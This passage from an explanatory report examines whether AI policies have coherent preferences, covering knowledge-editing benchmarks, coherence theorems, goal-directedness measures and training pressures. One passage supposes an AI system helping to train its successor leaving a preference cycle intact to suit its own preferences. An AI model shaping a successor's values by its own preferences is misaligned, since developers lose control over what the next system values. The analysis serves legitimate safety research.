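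True-or-false questions avoid this problem, and the edits did poorly on them too. After edits with another method called MEMIT, Qwen completed 93.4% of sentences with the new answer but judged only 37.3% of the corresponding statements correctly. Llama, Qwen and GPT-J are much smaller than current frontier models, which may store facts differently.

### From one fact to related facts

Consistency involves relations between facts, so it demands more than answering paraphrases correctly. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark called RippleEdits to test whether an edit carries over to such facts. *SUIT* (2025), which proposes a new editing method, applied the benchmark to 100 single edits about well-known subjects. With AlphaEdit, the results were as follows:

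| Type of question | Example, after moving the tower to Rome | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject | Where is *la tour Eiffel*? | 100% |
| The new fact plus a fact about the new answer | Which country is the tower in? | 48% |
| A logical consequence of the edited relation | Which iron tower does Rome contain? | 21% |
| The new fact reached through a different subject | Where is Gustave Eiffel's most famous tower? | 0% |

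The examples in the table are illustrations, not items from the benchmark. The new method did slightly better on logical consequences, at 26%, and also scored zero on questions that began from a different subject. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran the same benchmark on LLaDA and Dream, which fill in gaps throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. Accuracy on logical consequences was 33% for LLaDA and 50% for Dream, but these figures cover only nine edited facts for LLaDA and eight for Dream.

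Weak reasoning can't fully explain the models' low scores. The best method in the original RippleEdits experiments left the weights unchanged and stated the new fact in the prompt, so the models could draw more of the conclusions when the fact was in the prompt than when it was edited into their weights.

These results are compatible with Budding's claim about single facts. A model may have a common cause behind every way of saying that the tower is in Paris, but a separate cause behind saying that it is in France. Editing the city would then leave the country unchanged and produce a contradiction, much as reversing one answer in the table policy produces a cycle. But the editing methods may also be missing a shared mechanism. An edit that fails to spread shows that changing those particular weights was not enough, which is weak evidence that the model has no shared mechanism anywhere.

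### Partly shared mechanisms

A network could also fall between the table policy and the score policy. Suppose a fruit policy uses scores for 14 pairs but has a stored exception that picks the grape over the apple. Its choices then form cycles, such as apple over banana, banana over grape and grape over apple. Raising the grape's score to 7 would change four choices at once and remove every cycle. So a policy can violate transitivity even when it contains most of the structure that would normally guarantee it.

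*Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) compares two ways to understand such cases. In Smolensky's account, a rule describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour, but the network has no knowledge of the rule, even tacitly. In what the paper calls a "rogue" account, one of two systems, or one aspect of a single system, embodies the rule. The policy with the exception fits the rogue account because its scores produce 14 of its choices.

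Measuring how much of the mechanism is shared is more informative than asking only whether a policy meets Davies's conditions. If a policy used scores alone, raising the grape to the top would change five choices, so a tester could report how many of the five change. For stored facts, *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) measures how much a model's internal representations of different facts overlap. This overlap correlated with the side effects of edits 62% more strongly, on average, than earlier gradient-based measures did. The paper cautions that this correlation doesn't show that the overlap causes the side effects.

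### Whether to call it knowledge

Some philosophers object to calling tacit knowledge a kind of knowledge. Knowledge usually involves belief, and believing that Paris is the capital of France requires some concept of a capital. But a speaker can tacitly know a grammatical rule without having the concepts needed to state it. People can also use a belief for many purposes, whereas a tacitly known rule of grammar mostly helps them produce and understand sentences. Budding keeps the word "knowledge" because Davies and AI researchers use it, and leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense.

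The score policy's structure matches the rule "pick the fruit with the higher score", and its choices are transitive because numbers are ordered. It has no concept of transitivity. If we said that it knows preferences should be transitive, a reader might wrongly expect it to apply that axiom to other shoppers' choices, for example by spotting a cycle in them.

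## Is every policy coherent under some description?

Every policy is coherent under some description, because we can always write down a reward function that rewards exactly what the policy does. Rationalising behaviour, which means finding a utility or reward function under which it is optimal, is therefore a useful test only if we limit the permitted functions. Researchers have proposed several limits, and a policy can pass under one and fail under another.

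### A reward for doing whatever it does

Suppose an agent with an apple will pay a penny to swap it for a cherry, another penny to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. After three trades it has an apple again and is three pence poorer. A money pump is a series of trades like this, in which the agent accepts each trade but ends up worse off by its own preferences.

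Now let $h$ be the history of everything that has happened so far and $a$ the agent's next action, and define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent earns a reward of 1 for each trade and would have earned less by refusing any of them. By this measure it did as well as possible, so it was never money-pumped. The same method works for any deterministic policy, including that of a robot that only twitches. If some actions end the episode early, the reward must drop to zero permanently after the first departure from the policy. Otherwise, the agent could earn more by departing once to keep the episode going.

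Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this construction against the idea that coherence theorems show that advanced AI will pursue goals. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not imply goal-directed behaviour. According to the comment, this is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. By "goal-directed" she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. As her title suggests, she claims that there is a pressure on systems to behave this way, which can exist even if every policy maximises something.

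The construction shows that the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem constrain behaviour very little when the outcomes are whole histories, though it doesn't refute the theorem. Independence and continuity are about lotteries, and a single deterministic run contains none. Transitivity only requires a ranking of histories, and we can always put the actual history at the top. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes this point about any history of behaviour. The axioms constrain behaviour more when the outcomes are things like apples, which appear in many different choices.

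### Describing outcomes more finely

We can also remove a preference cycle without mentioning rewards, by describing the outcomes in more detail. Suppose a commuter drives rather than taking the bus, takes the bus rather than biking, and bikes rather than driving. These choices form a cycle if there are only three outcomes. But we can count "driving when the alternative was the bus" and "driving when the alternative was biking" as separate outcomes, and split the other two options in the same way. Each of the six resulting outcomes occurs in only one choice, so we can fit all three choices by giving the chosen outcomes a utility of 1 and the rejected ones a utility of 0.

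This might be the right description of her. Perhaps she finds driving more comfortable than the bus but feels lazy if she drives when she could have cycled. However, the same kind of redescription can make any circular preferences coherent. We also can't check the new preferences by offering her a choice between "driving when the alternative was the bus" and "driving when the alternative was cycling", because the offer itself would change the alternatives.

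The philosopher John Broome proposed that we should distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Feeling lazy might be such a difference, but the day of the week usually wouldn't be. Under this rule, transitivity again excludes some patterns of choice. But applying the rule requires some judgments about what a system should value, and testers liked structural constraints because applying them didn't require such judgments.

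### Rewards on final states only

Another way to give the claim that a policy is coherent some content is to restrict what the reward can depend on. Suppose a north corridor and a south corridor are equally long, and both open on rooms X and Y. A policy enters X from the north corridor and Y from the south corridor. If the reward depends only on the final room, the first choice is optimal only if X is worth at least as much as Y, and the second only if Y is worth at least as much as X. The policy is therefore optimal only under indifference between the rooms. If the reward can also depend on the corridor, a reward of 1 for entering X from the north or Y from the south, and 0 otherwise, makes the policy optimal without indifference.

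The corridors have to be equally long because a longer walk to one room can justify choosing the other. Suppose X is worth 1, Y is worth 1.05, and each extra step multiplies a room's value by 0.9. Y is better when the rooms are equally far away. If Y is one step further, it is worth only 0.945, so X is better.

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, generalise the corridor argument. In their setting, the current state and action fully determine the next state, and only the state at a final time $T$ has value. The value of an earlier state is the best value the agent can still reach from it:

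$$V(s,t)=\max_{s'} V(s',t+1),$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states reachable in one step. A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a reachable state with the highest value. If it sometimes picks state $A$ over $B$ and sometimes $B$ over $A$ at the same time step, both must have the same value. The final states that the policy reaches from $A$ and from $B$ must then also have the same value. These equalities can form chains: if X must equal Y and Y must equal Z, then X must equal Z. The theorem is that a policy is optimal only under complete indifference exactly when such chains link all the final states.

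This is a weak requirement. Suppose we add a room Z that the policy enters whenever it can. If we give Z a value of 1 and X and Y a value of 0, the policy is optimal however erratically it chooses between X and Y. A policy could choose erratically among 99 of 100 rooms and still meet the requirement.

A policy that seems sensible can also fail the theorem's test. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the agent can move from any state to any other at every step, but its policy is to always stay put. Because the policy never leaves one state for another, all states must be worth the same. If moving used energy and the reward counted energy, staying put could be optimal.

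Wentworth and Lorell accept that any policy is optimal for some reward if rewards can fall on earlier steps. They think coherence is about whether a system maximises utility over something specific, and that it is most informative when the agent chooses actions for their effects far in the future. They expect their result to extend to nearly optimal policies, where inconsistent choices would show that two values are close rather than equal. Their proof does not cover an agent that is unsure which state it is in.

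### Drawing rewards at random

The theorem only sorts policies into two groups. A 2024 project mentored by Richard Ngo proposed a measure of degree, which Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, developed further. It compares two ways of generating a policy. One draws a reward function at random and finds a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it. The other draws an action at random for each state. The coherence of a policy $\pi_0$ is

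$$C(\pi_0)=\frac{P(\pi_0\mid \text{random reward, then optimise})}{P(\pi_0\mid \text{random actions})}.$$

A score above 1 means that optimising a random reward is more likely to produce the policy than choosing actions at random.

There are four possible policies for the two corridors, so random actions produce each with probability 1/4. If only the rooms carry random rewards, X is worth more half the time, and the optimal policy then enters X from both corridors. Otherwise it enters Y from both. Each of these policies has probability 1/2 and scores 2, and the two policies that switch rooms score 0. The scores change if the reward can also depend on the route:

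| What carries an independent random reward | Same room from both corridors | Different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms only | 2 | 0 |
| Rooms and routes, added together | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| Routes only | 1 | 1 |

Here a route is a corridor and the room entered from it, and all the rewards come from the same continuous distribution. With rewards only on routes, the measure gives the policies the same score, which is a numerical version of the triviality objection.

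Larger problems have too many policies to count. With 10 states and four actions there are $4^{10}$, or about a million. The project therefore trained a classifier. Suppose we flip a fair coin and generate a policy by optimising a random reward if it lands heads, and by random actions if it lands tails. Write $a$ for the probability of $\pi_0$ given heads, $b$ for its probability given tails, and $P$ for the probability of heads given that we got $\pi_0$. By Bayes' rule,

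$$P=\frac{\tfrac12 a}{\tfrac12 a+\tfrac12 b}=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{a}{b}=C(\pi_0).$$

A classifier that learns to guess how the coin landed therefore estimates coherence. In the corridors with rewards on rooms only, a policy that always enters X has $P=2/3$ and a score of 2, as before. For very coherent policies, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in $P$, because raising $P$ from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the score from 99 to 999.

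Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small decision problems with 10 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, which makes a reward worth 10% less for each step of delay. Every state had a self-loop, an action that leaves the agent where it is. They optimised policies for random rewards in half the problems and chose actions at random in the other half. The number of self-loops a policy took was the best predictor of whether it was optimised or random, followed by the number of exits from the states it visited. Optimised policies tended to take fewer self-loops and visit states with more exits. Combining features added little accuracy, and a neural network did no better than logistic regression, a much simpler method.

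Xu and Rivera connect these features with power-seeking, because an agent that keeps moving through well-connected states has more options open to it. But the result also depends on the kinds of worlds and rewards they sampled. A policy that aimed to stay where it started would take many self-loops, so a classifier that relied on self-loops would give it a low score. They also tried worlds with less structure, where optimising random rewards produced a nearly uniform spread of policies, so nearly every policy would score close to 1.

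A follow-up used Taxi, a simple game in which a cab collects and delivers a passenger. The researchers trained 50 policies with random rewards on final states only and 50 with random rewards on every step, each for 1,000 games, then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. When they changed 70 to 80 actions in working policies so that the cab got stuck in loops, the classifier rated those policies lower. However, its ratings of ordinary Taxi policies also began to fall once those policies had trained for more than about 10,000 games, so it may have partly learned to recognize briefly trained policies.

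Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta language model from 2023, on mathematics problems. For some copies, the training signal came from one random token in each sequence, and for others it came from every token. A classifier trained on the copies' internal activations correctly ranked copies fine-tuned on different problems, from one token to ten tokens to all tokens. This is evidence that sparse training leaves a detectable trace, but much weaker evidence about goals, because a signal from one random token doesn't give a model a distant outcome to aim for.

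### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. They measure how much better we can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it pursues a utility function $U$ than by guessing at random. For a single decision, the prediction is

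$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'}e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid d',s]}},$$

where $d$ is the decision, $s$ is what the agent observes, and $\beta$ sets how reliably it picks the better option. At $\beta=0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it almost always picks the best option. This is the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility, so it assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. With $n$ possible decisions, maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is

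$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(d\mid s)-\log \tfrac1n\right].$$

In the paper's example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it otherwise. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth $-1$. The best prediction also gives the mouse an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese, which requires $e^{2\beta}=4$, or $\beta=\log 2$. The average log-probability of its moves is then $0.8\log 0.8+0.2\log 0.2\approx-0.50$. Random guessing gives $\log\tfrac12\approx-0.69$, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always moves away from it, because $\beta$ can be negative and its behaviour is just as predictable.

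If we don't know the utility function, we can take the policy's highest score over a class of utility functions. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in either of the two corridors. If utility depends only on the final room, a policy that always enters X scores 0.69 and one that enters a different room from each corridor scores 0. If utility can also depend on the corridor, both score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if the class is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very informative.

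MEG takes a maximum over the class of reward functions, so enlarging the class can raise a score but never lower it. The sampling measure instead spreads probability over all the rewards, so adding route rewards lowered the score of the consistent corridor policies from 2 to 4/3.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where the agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. As they made a good policy more random, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and scored the optimal policy for each size. The score with respect to the actual reward fell as the goal grew, since more policies did well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. But the highest score over a class of utility functions stayed high, because the optimal policies headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed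 at those squares alone. The best-scoring utility function may therefore be narrower than the reward that produced the policy.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so that purposeful and random movement look the same. They also ask whether a mouse that runs to the cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. The black hole is not a serious problem for MEG, because MEG measures evidence and behaviour in that maze gives none either way. The question about the cheese is harder, because the score of 0.19, though an objective fact about a policy and a utility function, depends on which utility function someone chooses.

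In a later measure, the assigned task determines that choice. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on the task with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means performance no better than random actions. For example, if random actions build 2-block towers on average, a model that could build 10-block towers but builds 6-block ones scores $(6-2)/(10-2)=0.5$. A weak model can still score 1 if it fully uses its capabilities. The measure doesn't cover goals that nobody assigned, and it depends on estimating the model's capabilities correctly.

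### Choosing a restriction

One reason to prefer some rewards over others is that they are simpler. In a world with 10 states and four actions, specifying a policy takes 20 bits, because there are $4^{10}=2^{20}$ possible policies. A reward for doing exactly what the policy does takes just as many bits, so it is no shorter than a list of the actions. A reward for ending in one particular state takes only about 3.3 bits, since $\log_2 10\approx3.3$. But simplicity depends on the language of description, as it did with Kripke's quus. If "the home room" means X for anyone who came from the north and Y for anyone who came from the south, then "end in the home room" is a short description of the policy that switches rooms.

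The tester's purpose can also justify restricting which rewards the test considers. Someone worried that an AI system will steer events over years has good reason to use only rewards on distant outcomes, as Wentworth and Lorell do. A policy that fails this test may still be consistent about what happens in the next minute. The worry is a reason to run this test, but it isn't evidence that the policy's goals are about distant outcomes.

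A better reason to attribute one reward rather than another to a policy is that it predicts what the policy will do in new circumstances. Suppose a policy enters X from both the north and south corridors, and we open an equally long east corridor. A reward based on the final room that makes X the better room predicts that the policy will enter X again. A reward assigned to whatever the policy does predicts nothing until we have seen what the policy does. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest separating true goals from spurious ones by changing the system's circumstances and seeing which utility function still predicts its behaviour.

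If the policy enters Y from the east, the tester can count this against coherence or let the reward depend on the corridor after all. Distinguishing between corridors may be justified, for example if the east corridor is dark and the policy also changes rooms when we darken the others. If the distinction matters only in the case that prompted it, the tester has preserved the policy's coherence by giving up a prediction.

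## Does training push policies towards coherence?

Training pushes a policy towards coherence when incoherent choices lose reward and occur often during training. Otherwise the push is weak, and training on human text can even teach a policy to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Many AI safety researchers have still expected advanced AI systems to have coherent preferences, because of an argument about exploitation that doesn't depend on the details of training.

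### The exploitation argument

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the argument in roughly this form:

1. If an agent violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that guarantees it a loss.
2. Advanced AI systems will not be exploitable in this way.
3. So advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms and act as if they maximise expected utility.

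The words "as if" make this a conclusion about behaviour, so a system could satisfy it just by behaving in the right way. The conclusion is also trivial unless we restrict which utility functions count, since every policy maximises some utility function.

Writers on AI safety have often treated the claim about guaranteed losses as a theorem. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that the theorems they cite don't establish it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved which preferences a utility function can represent, but nothing about losses. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain credences rather than preferences. For example, someone with a credence of 90% in rain and 60% in no rain would pay 90p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't, so she would spend £1.50 to receive £1. The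 complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities if and only if no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

The claim about losses must therefore rest on money pumps, which need assumptions about how the agent chooses. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence in 2022, but Bales notes that nobody has produced one for continuity. The closest argument concerns an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but always takes B over a gamble between A and C, however small the risk of C. Such an agent would pay a penny to avoid any risk of C. That may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets a lower risk in return.

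### Incomplete preferences and declined options

Completeness matters most, because Gustafsson assumes it in his money-pump arguments for the other axioms. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to either one would make her prefer it, as it would with two identical pots of dollar bills. If adding the dollar doesn't create a preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which the completeness axiom forbids.

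Call the egg with a dollar A, the egg alone A−, and the album B. She prefers A to A−, but she has a gap between A and B and another between A− and B. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump:

1. She has A and can trade it for B. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may accept.
2. If she accepted, she can now trade B for A−. She doesn't prefer B to A−, so she may accept again.

If she accepts both trades, she has given up a dollar for nothing. But her preferences permit her to refuse either trade. To prevent this loss, Thornley proposes that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. She turned down A in the first trade, so under this rule she refuses A− in the second and keeps the album.

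He also proves that this rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. The rule forbids X because X is worse than A. Choosing Y would go against the agent's preferences only if Y were worse than X. But then, by transitivity, Y would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned down A.

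Gustafsson has a stronger money pump that is meant to make the loss unavoidable. It assumes that the rational choice at each step depends only on options the agent can still reach. Thornley's rule violates this assumption because A affects the second choice even when A can no longer be chosen. The assumption may be a reasonable requirement of rationality, but that isn't a reason to predict that AI systems will meet it, and an agent with gaps is safer if it violates the assumption.

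### Replies to Thornley

Some commenters on the essay objected mainly to its title, since the cited results are clearly theorems about some kind of coherence. Others objected to the rule itself. If an agent turns down X for a lottery and gets a bad outcome, the rule would forbid it from then accepting a slightly worse version of X, even if that is much better than what it now has. Thornley agreed and restricted the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new about the outcomes since it declined X.

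Another objection was that an agent that has gaps in its preferences but remembers its past choices will act as if its preferences were complete. Once it has chosen A over B, it must also choose A over a slightly worse version of B, and each choice adds more such commitments. Thornley accepted that enough varied choices would have this effect. But he said that the agent might take a very long time to reach that point, or never reach it, and that the gaps are visible in its behaviour until then.

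The rule also requires the agent to remember which options it has turned down. A language model that keeps no memory between conversations could trade A for B in one conversation and B for A− in the next. Its developers could give it a record of past choices, or it could follow a fixed ranking of options, which requires no record.

The most damaging reply concerns whether the agent knows the trades in advance. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C, which violates transitivity. It might choose C over A, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A, ending up two pence poorer than if it had chosen A at the start. An agent that foresaw the trades would avoid this. But Thornley conceded that he had become less convinced that we should assume such foresight when predicting advanced AI, so there may be some reason to expect transitive preferences.

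Even if his rule works, agents with gaps may still have a lot of structure. One commenter suggested that such an agent acts as if it rolled a die to pick a utility function before each game and then followed that function throughout. It would prefer A to B only if every function on the die ranked A higher. Thornley thought this roughly matched a known theorem. Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model AI behaviour, though he doesn't defend this.

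### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

The argument for the second premise is that developers, markets and AI tools will push AI systems to become more competent, and that being exploitable makes a system less competent. Bales doubts that this is enough. Companies also face strong competitive pressure, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Either these cycles rarely do companies much harm or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm.

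A preference cycle does no harm unless the relevant trades come up. Someone who wants to exploit an AI system can also use methods that work on perfectly coherent agents, such as lying. Removing every cycle takes effort that developers could spend on, say, improving the system's knowledge of financial markets. Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable when an agent distinguishes many possible states of the world.

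An AI system that helps to train its successor might have its own reason to leave a preference cycle alone. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make its successor's preferences transitive, it has to remove at least one of these. If the successor instead prefers A to C, it will sometimes give something up to get A rather than C, even though the original system prefers C.

Bales concludes that advanced AI probably won't be fully immune to exploitation. He accepts the weaker claim that AI systems will come closer to maximising expected utility than they otherwise would, especially in common situations and those where exploitation is a serious risk.

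### Grace's three routes

Grace also argues for a pressure and not a guarantee. She describes three routes by which incoherence could lead to change:

- The agent has an incentive to reform its own preferences.
- Whatever produces the agent, whether deliberate design or selection for success, has an incentive to make it more coherent.
- Coherent agents have some advantage when they compete with incoherent ones.

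In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes that the upgrade added. If the program has internal preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them inconsistently, it has a reason to change, even if we can rationalise the purchases by saying that it values exactly this sequence.

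According to AI Impacts, how far an agent can reform itself depends on whether it can detect its incoherence, risks enough loss to make fixing it a priority, treats the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences. A language model with fixed weights can't alter its preferences outside training, although it can still correct a choice within a conversation. The most relevant pressure towards coherence in current systems therefore comes from whatever produces them. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong any of these pressures are, and she points out that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

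### Bundles of heuristics

A rival view is that capable systems are collections of learned habits that apply in different contexts. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* defends a version of this view based on shard theory. In shard theory, values influence decisions when particular contexts activate them, and reinforcement strengthens them. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people came to value friendship and play for their own sake, and no single fixed utility function predicts their behaviour well. The essay suggests that trained AI systems will similarly run whatever computations accompanied good performance in the past. It presents this as low-confidence speculation and calls for experiments on whether systems become more coherent with more training.

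Useful habits can easily produce cyclic preferences. Suppose a shopping policy chooses between kettles that cost £10, £14 and £18, and the more expensive ones are better. It picks the better kettle unless that costs over £5 more, in which case it picks the cheaper one. It will choose the £14 kettle over the £10 one, the £18 kettle over the £14 one, and the £10 kettle over the £18 one.

Whether the cycle will survive further training depends on how much reward the policy loses because of it and how often the policy faces the choices involved. We can't predict this just by describing the policy as a bundle of habits.

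### What reward training reaches

Reward training tries to raise expected return, the average total reward per episode, where an episode is one complete attempt at a task. We can write it as

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\right]=\sum_s n_\pi(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a),$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $n_\pi(s)$ is the average number of times per episode that the policy meets that situation. If the policy never meets a situation, $n_\pi(s)=0$ and its choices there drop out of the sum. Two policies that differ only in such situations have exactly the same return. A policy can therefore be optimal in training and still choose in cycles in situations that training never visits.

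An optimal policy's choices have to fit the training reward in the situations it meets. If the reward depends only on which kettle it buys, and no two kettles earn the same reward, the policy always picks the kettle that earns more, so its choices are transitive. But real training stops short of the optimum, and rare mistakes have little effect on return. Suppose each more expensive kettle earns half a unit more reward than the one before, after allowing for price, and the policy loses one unit whenever it picks the £10 kettle over the £18 one. If it meets this choice once per thousand episodes, the mistake lowers return by an average of $0.001\times1=0.001$ units per episode. If an average episode earns 100 units, correcting the mistake raises return by one part in 100,000.

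The signal is weaker still if the policy rarely tries the better option. Let $p$ be the probability that it picks the £18 kettle in that choice, and suppose a single weight $w$ sets this probability through $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$. The gradient is then

$$\frac{dJ}{dw}=0.001\times p(1-p)\times 1.$$

The gradient is 0.00025 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.00001 when $p$ is 0.01. An equally valuable choice that came up in every episode would have a gradient a thousand times as large.

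Training can remove a rare mistake indirectly, because the network uses the same weights in many situations. If the £5 threshold also causes bad purchases of toasters and lamps, training on those may change the threshold and correct the kettle purchases too. A policy that learned a score for each option could also stay transitive in situations it never met. Whether this happens depends on what the network learned in common cases, because the reward doesn't distinguish between policies that differ only in situations that training never visits. Bales likewise suggests we might expect systems to approximate expected-utility maximisers in environments similar to the training environment.

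Some kinds of incoherence hurt performance more on longer tasks. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance at each step of undoing its earlier work. It will get through a 10-step task without doing so about 90% of the time, but a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. Training on long tasks therefore selects much more strongly against this fault, though it may select no more strongly against cyclic preferences among kettles.

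A policy can also be used differently after training than during it. A customer who discovers the kettle cycle could offer the same three choices all day. The mistake would then be expensive, but it would affect the weights only if developers trained on those conversations.

### Imitating many authors

Language models first learn to predict text by many people, and this can create cycles even if every author has transitive preferences. Suppose the authors fall into three equal groups, which rank foods as Alice, Bob and Carol ranked the plans:

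| Share of authors | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Apples | Bananas | Chocolate |
| One third | Bananas | Chocolate | Apples |
| One third | Chocolate | Apples | Bananas |

If nothing in the text identifies the author's group, the best prediction is that the author picks apples over bananas, bananas over chocolate, and chocolate over apples, each with probability 2/3. If we say that a policy prefers whatever it picks more than half the time, a perfect predictor has cyclic preferences. Training penalises removing the cycle. For example, to stop preferring chocolate to apples, the model would have to lower its probability of picking chocolate to 1/2 or less. This would raise its average prediction error on that question (the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer) from about 0.637 to at least 0.693.

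Probabilities of events combine more easily. If each author's credences in rain and no rain sum to one, so do the averages across authors. A model that reproduced those averages would be coherent on this point. Real training text won't represent each author equally on both questions, though, so its averages may not sum to one.

Context can restore transitivity by revealing which group the author belongs to. After a page by someone from the first group, the best predictions follow that group's ranking. A model may therefore be coherent within one conversation but incoherent across conversations. Human authors also have preferential gaps, and a commenter on Thornley's essay suggested that an AI system might learn to mimic them.

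Preference fine-tuning could reduce this mixture by training the model to answer as one consistent assistant, but it could also make the cycle worse. Suppose raters divide into the same three groups and judge the model's answers to each question separately. Two thirds will favour "apples" when the question is apples or bananas, and so on around the cycle. A scoring model fitted to these judgements would give the majority answer a higher score on each question. A policy trained only to maximise the score would then follow the cycle every time, whereas the original model made each choice in the cycle with probability 2/3. Developers often penalise large departures from the original model, which would limit this effect.

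### When the environment predicts the policy

The rewards available to a policy can also depend on predictions of what it will do, as in Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. In one version, a closed box contains either 1,000 units of reward or nothing, and an open box contains one unit. The policy can take the closed box alone or both boxes. Before each episode, the environment reads the policy's probability $p$ of taking only the closed box and fills that box with probability $p$. It has no access to the action the policy will sample.

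A value-based learner estimates the reward of each action and shifts towards the action with the higher estimate. While the policy has a given $p$, the average rewards are

$$Q(\text{closed box only})=1000p,\qquad Q(\text{both boxes})=1000p+1.$$

Taking both boxes always earns one unit more, so the learner moves towards taking both. This lowers $p$ and empties the closed box. The learner ends up earning one unit per episode, while a policy that always took only the closed box would earn 1,000.

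Bell and co-authors proved a general result about such environments in 2021. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises it as showing that value-based learners can converge only to ratifiable policies, and so may fail to converge to an optimal one. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is among the best available, given how the environment responds to the policy. Always taking only the closed box is not ratifiable here, because the environment then fills the box every time, and taking both would earn 1,001.

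The simple reward update from the start of this report has the same problem. It credits the reward to the action and leaves out the effect of $p$ on the contents of the box. The average change in $p$ is proportional to $1000p-(1000p+1)=-1$, so the update also moves the policy towards taking both boxes. Running each policy for many episodes and comparing the totals would favour taking only the closed box, by 1,000 to 1.

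The learner's final policy is consistent in one sense, because the learner can't gain by changing its action while the environment's prediction stays fixed. But another available policy earns a thousand times as much. Training can therefore settle on a policy that has large regret even though each of its actions is the best response to its circumstances.

### Evidence from training

Most of the recent evidence comes from comparing finished models. *Utility Engineering* and *AI Revealed Preferences* both report fewer preference cycles in more capable models, although *Incoherent Values?* finds that models still often contradict their own orderings.

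The more capable of the 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) may also differ from the rest in their data and fine-tuning, as may the larger models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). *Incoherent Values?* (2026) also compared finished models, so none of these results isolates how a single model changes during training.

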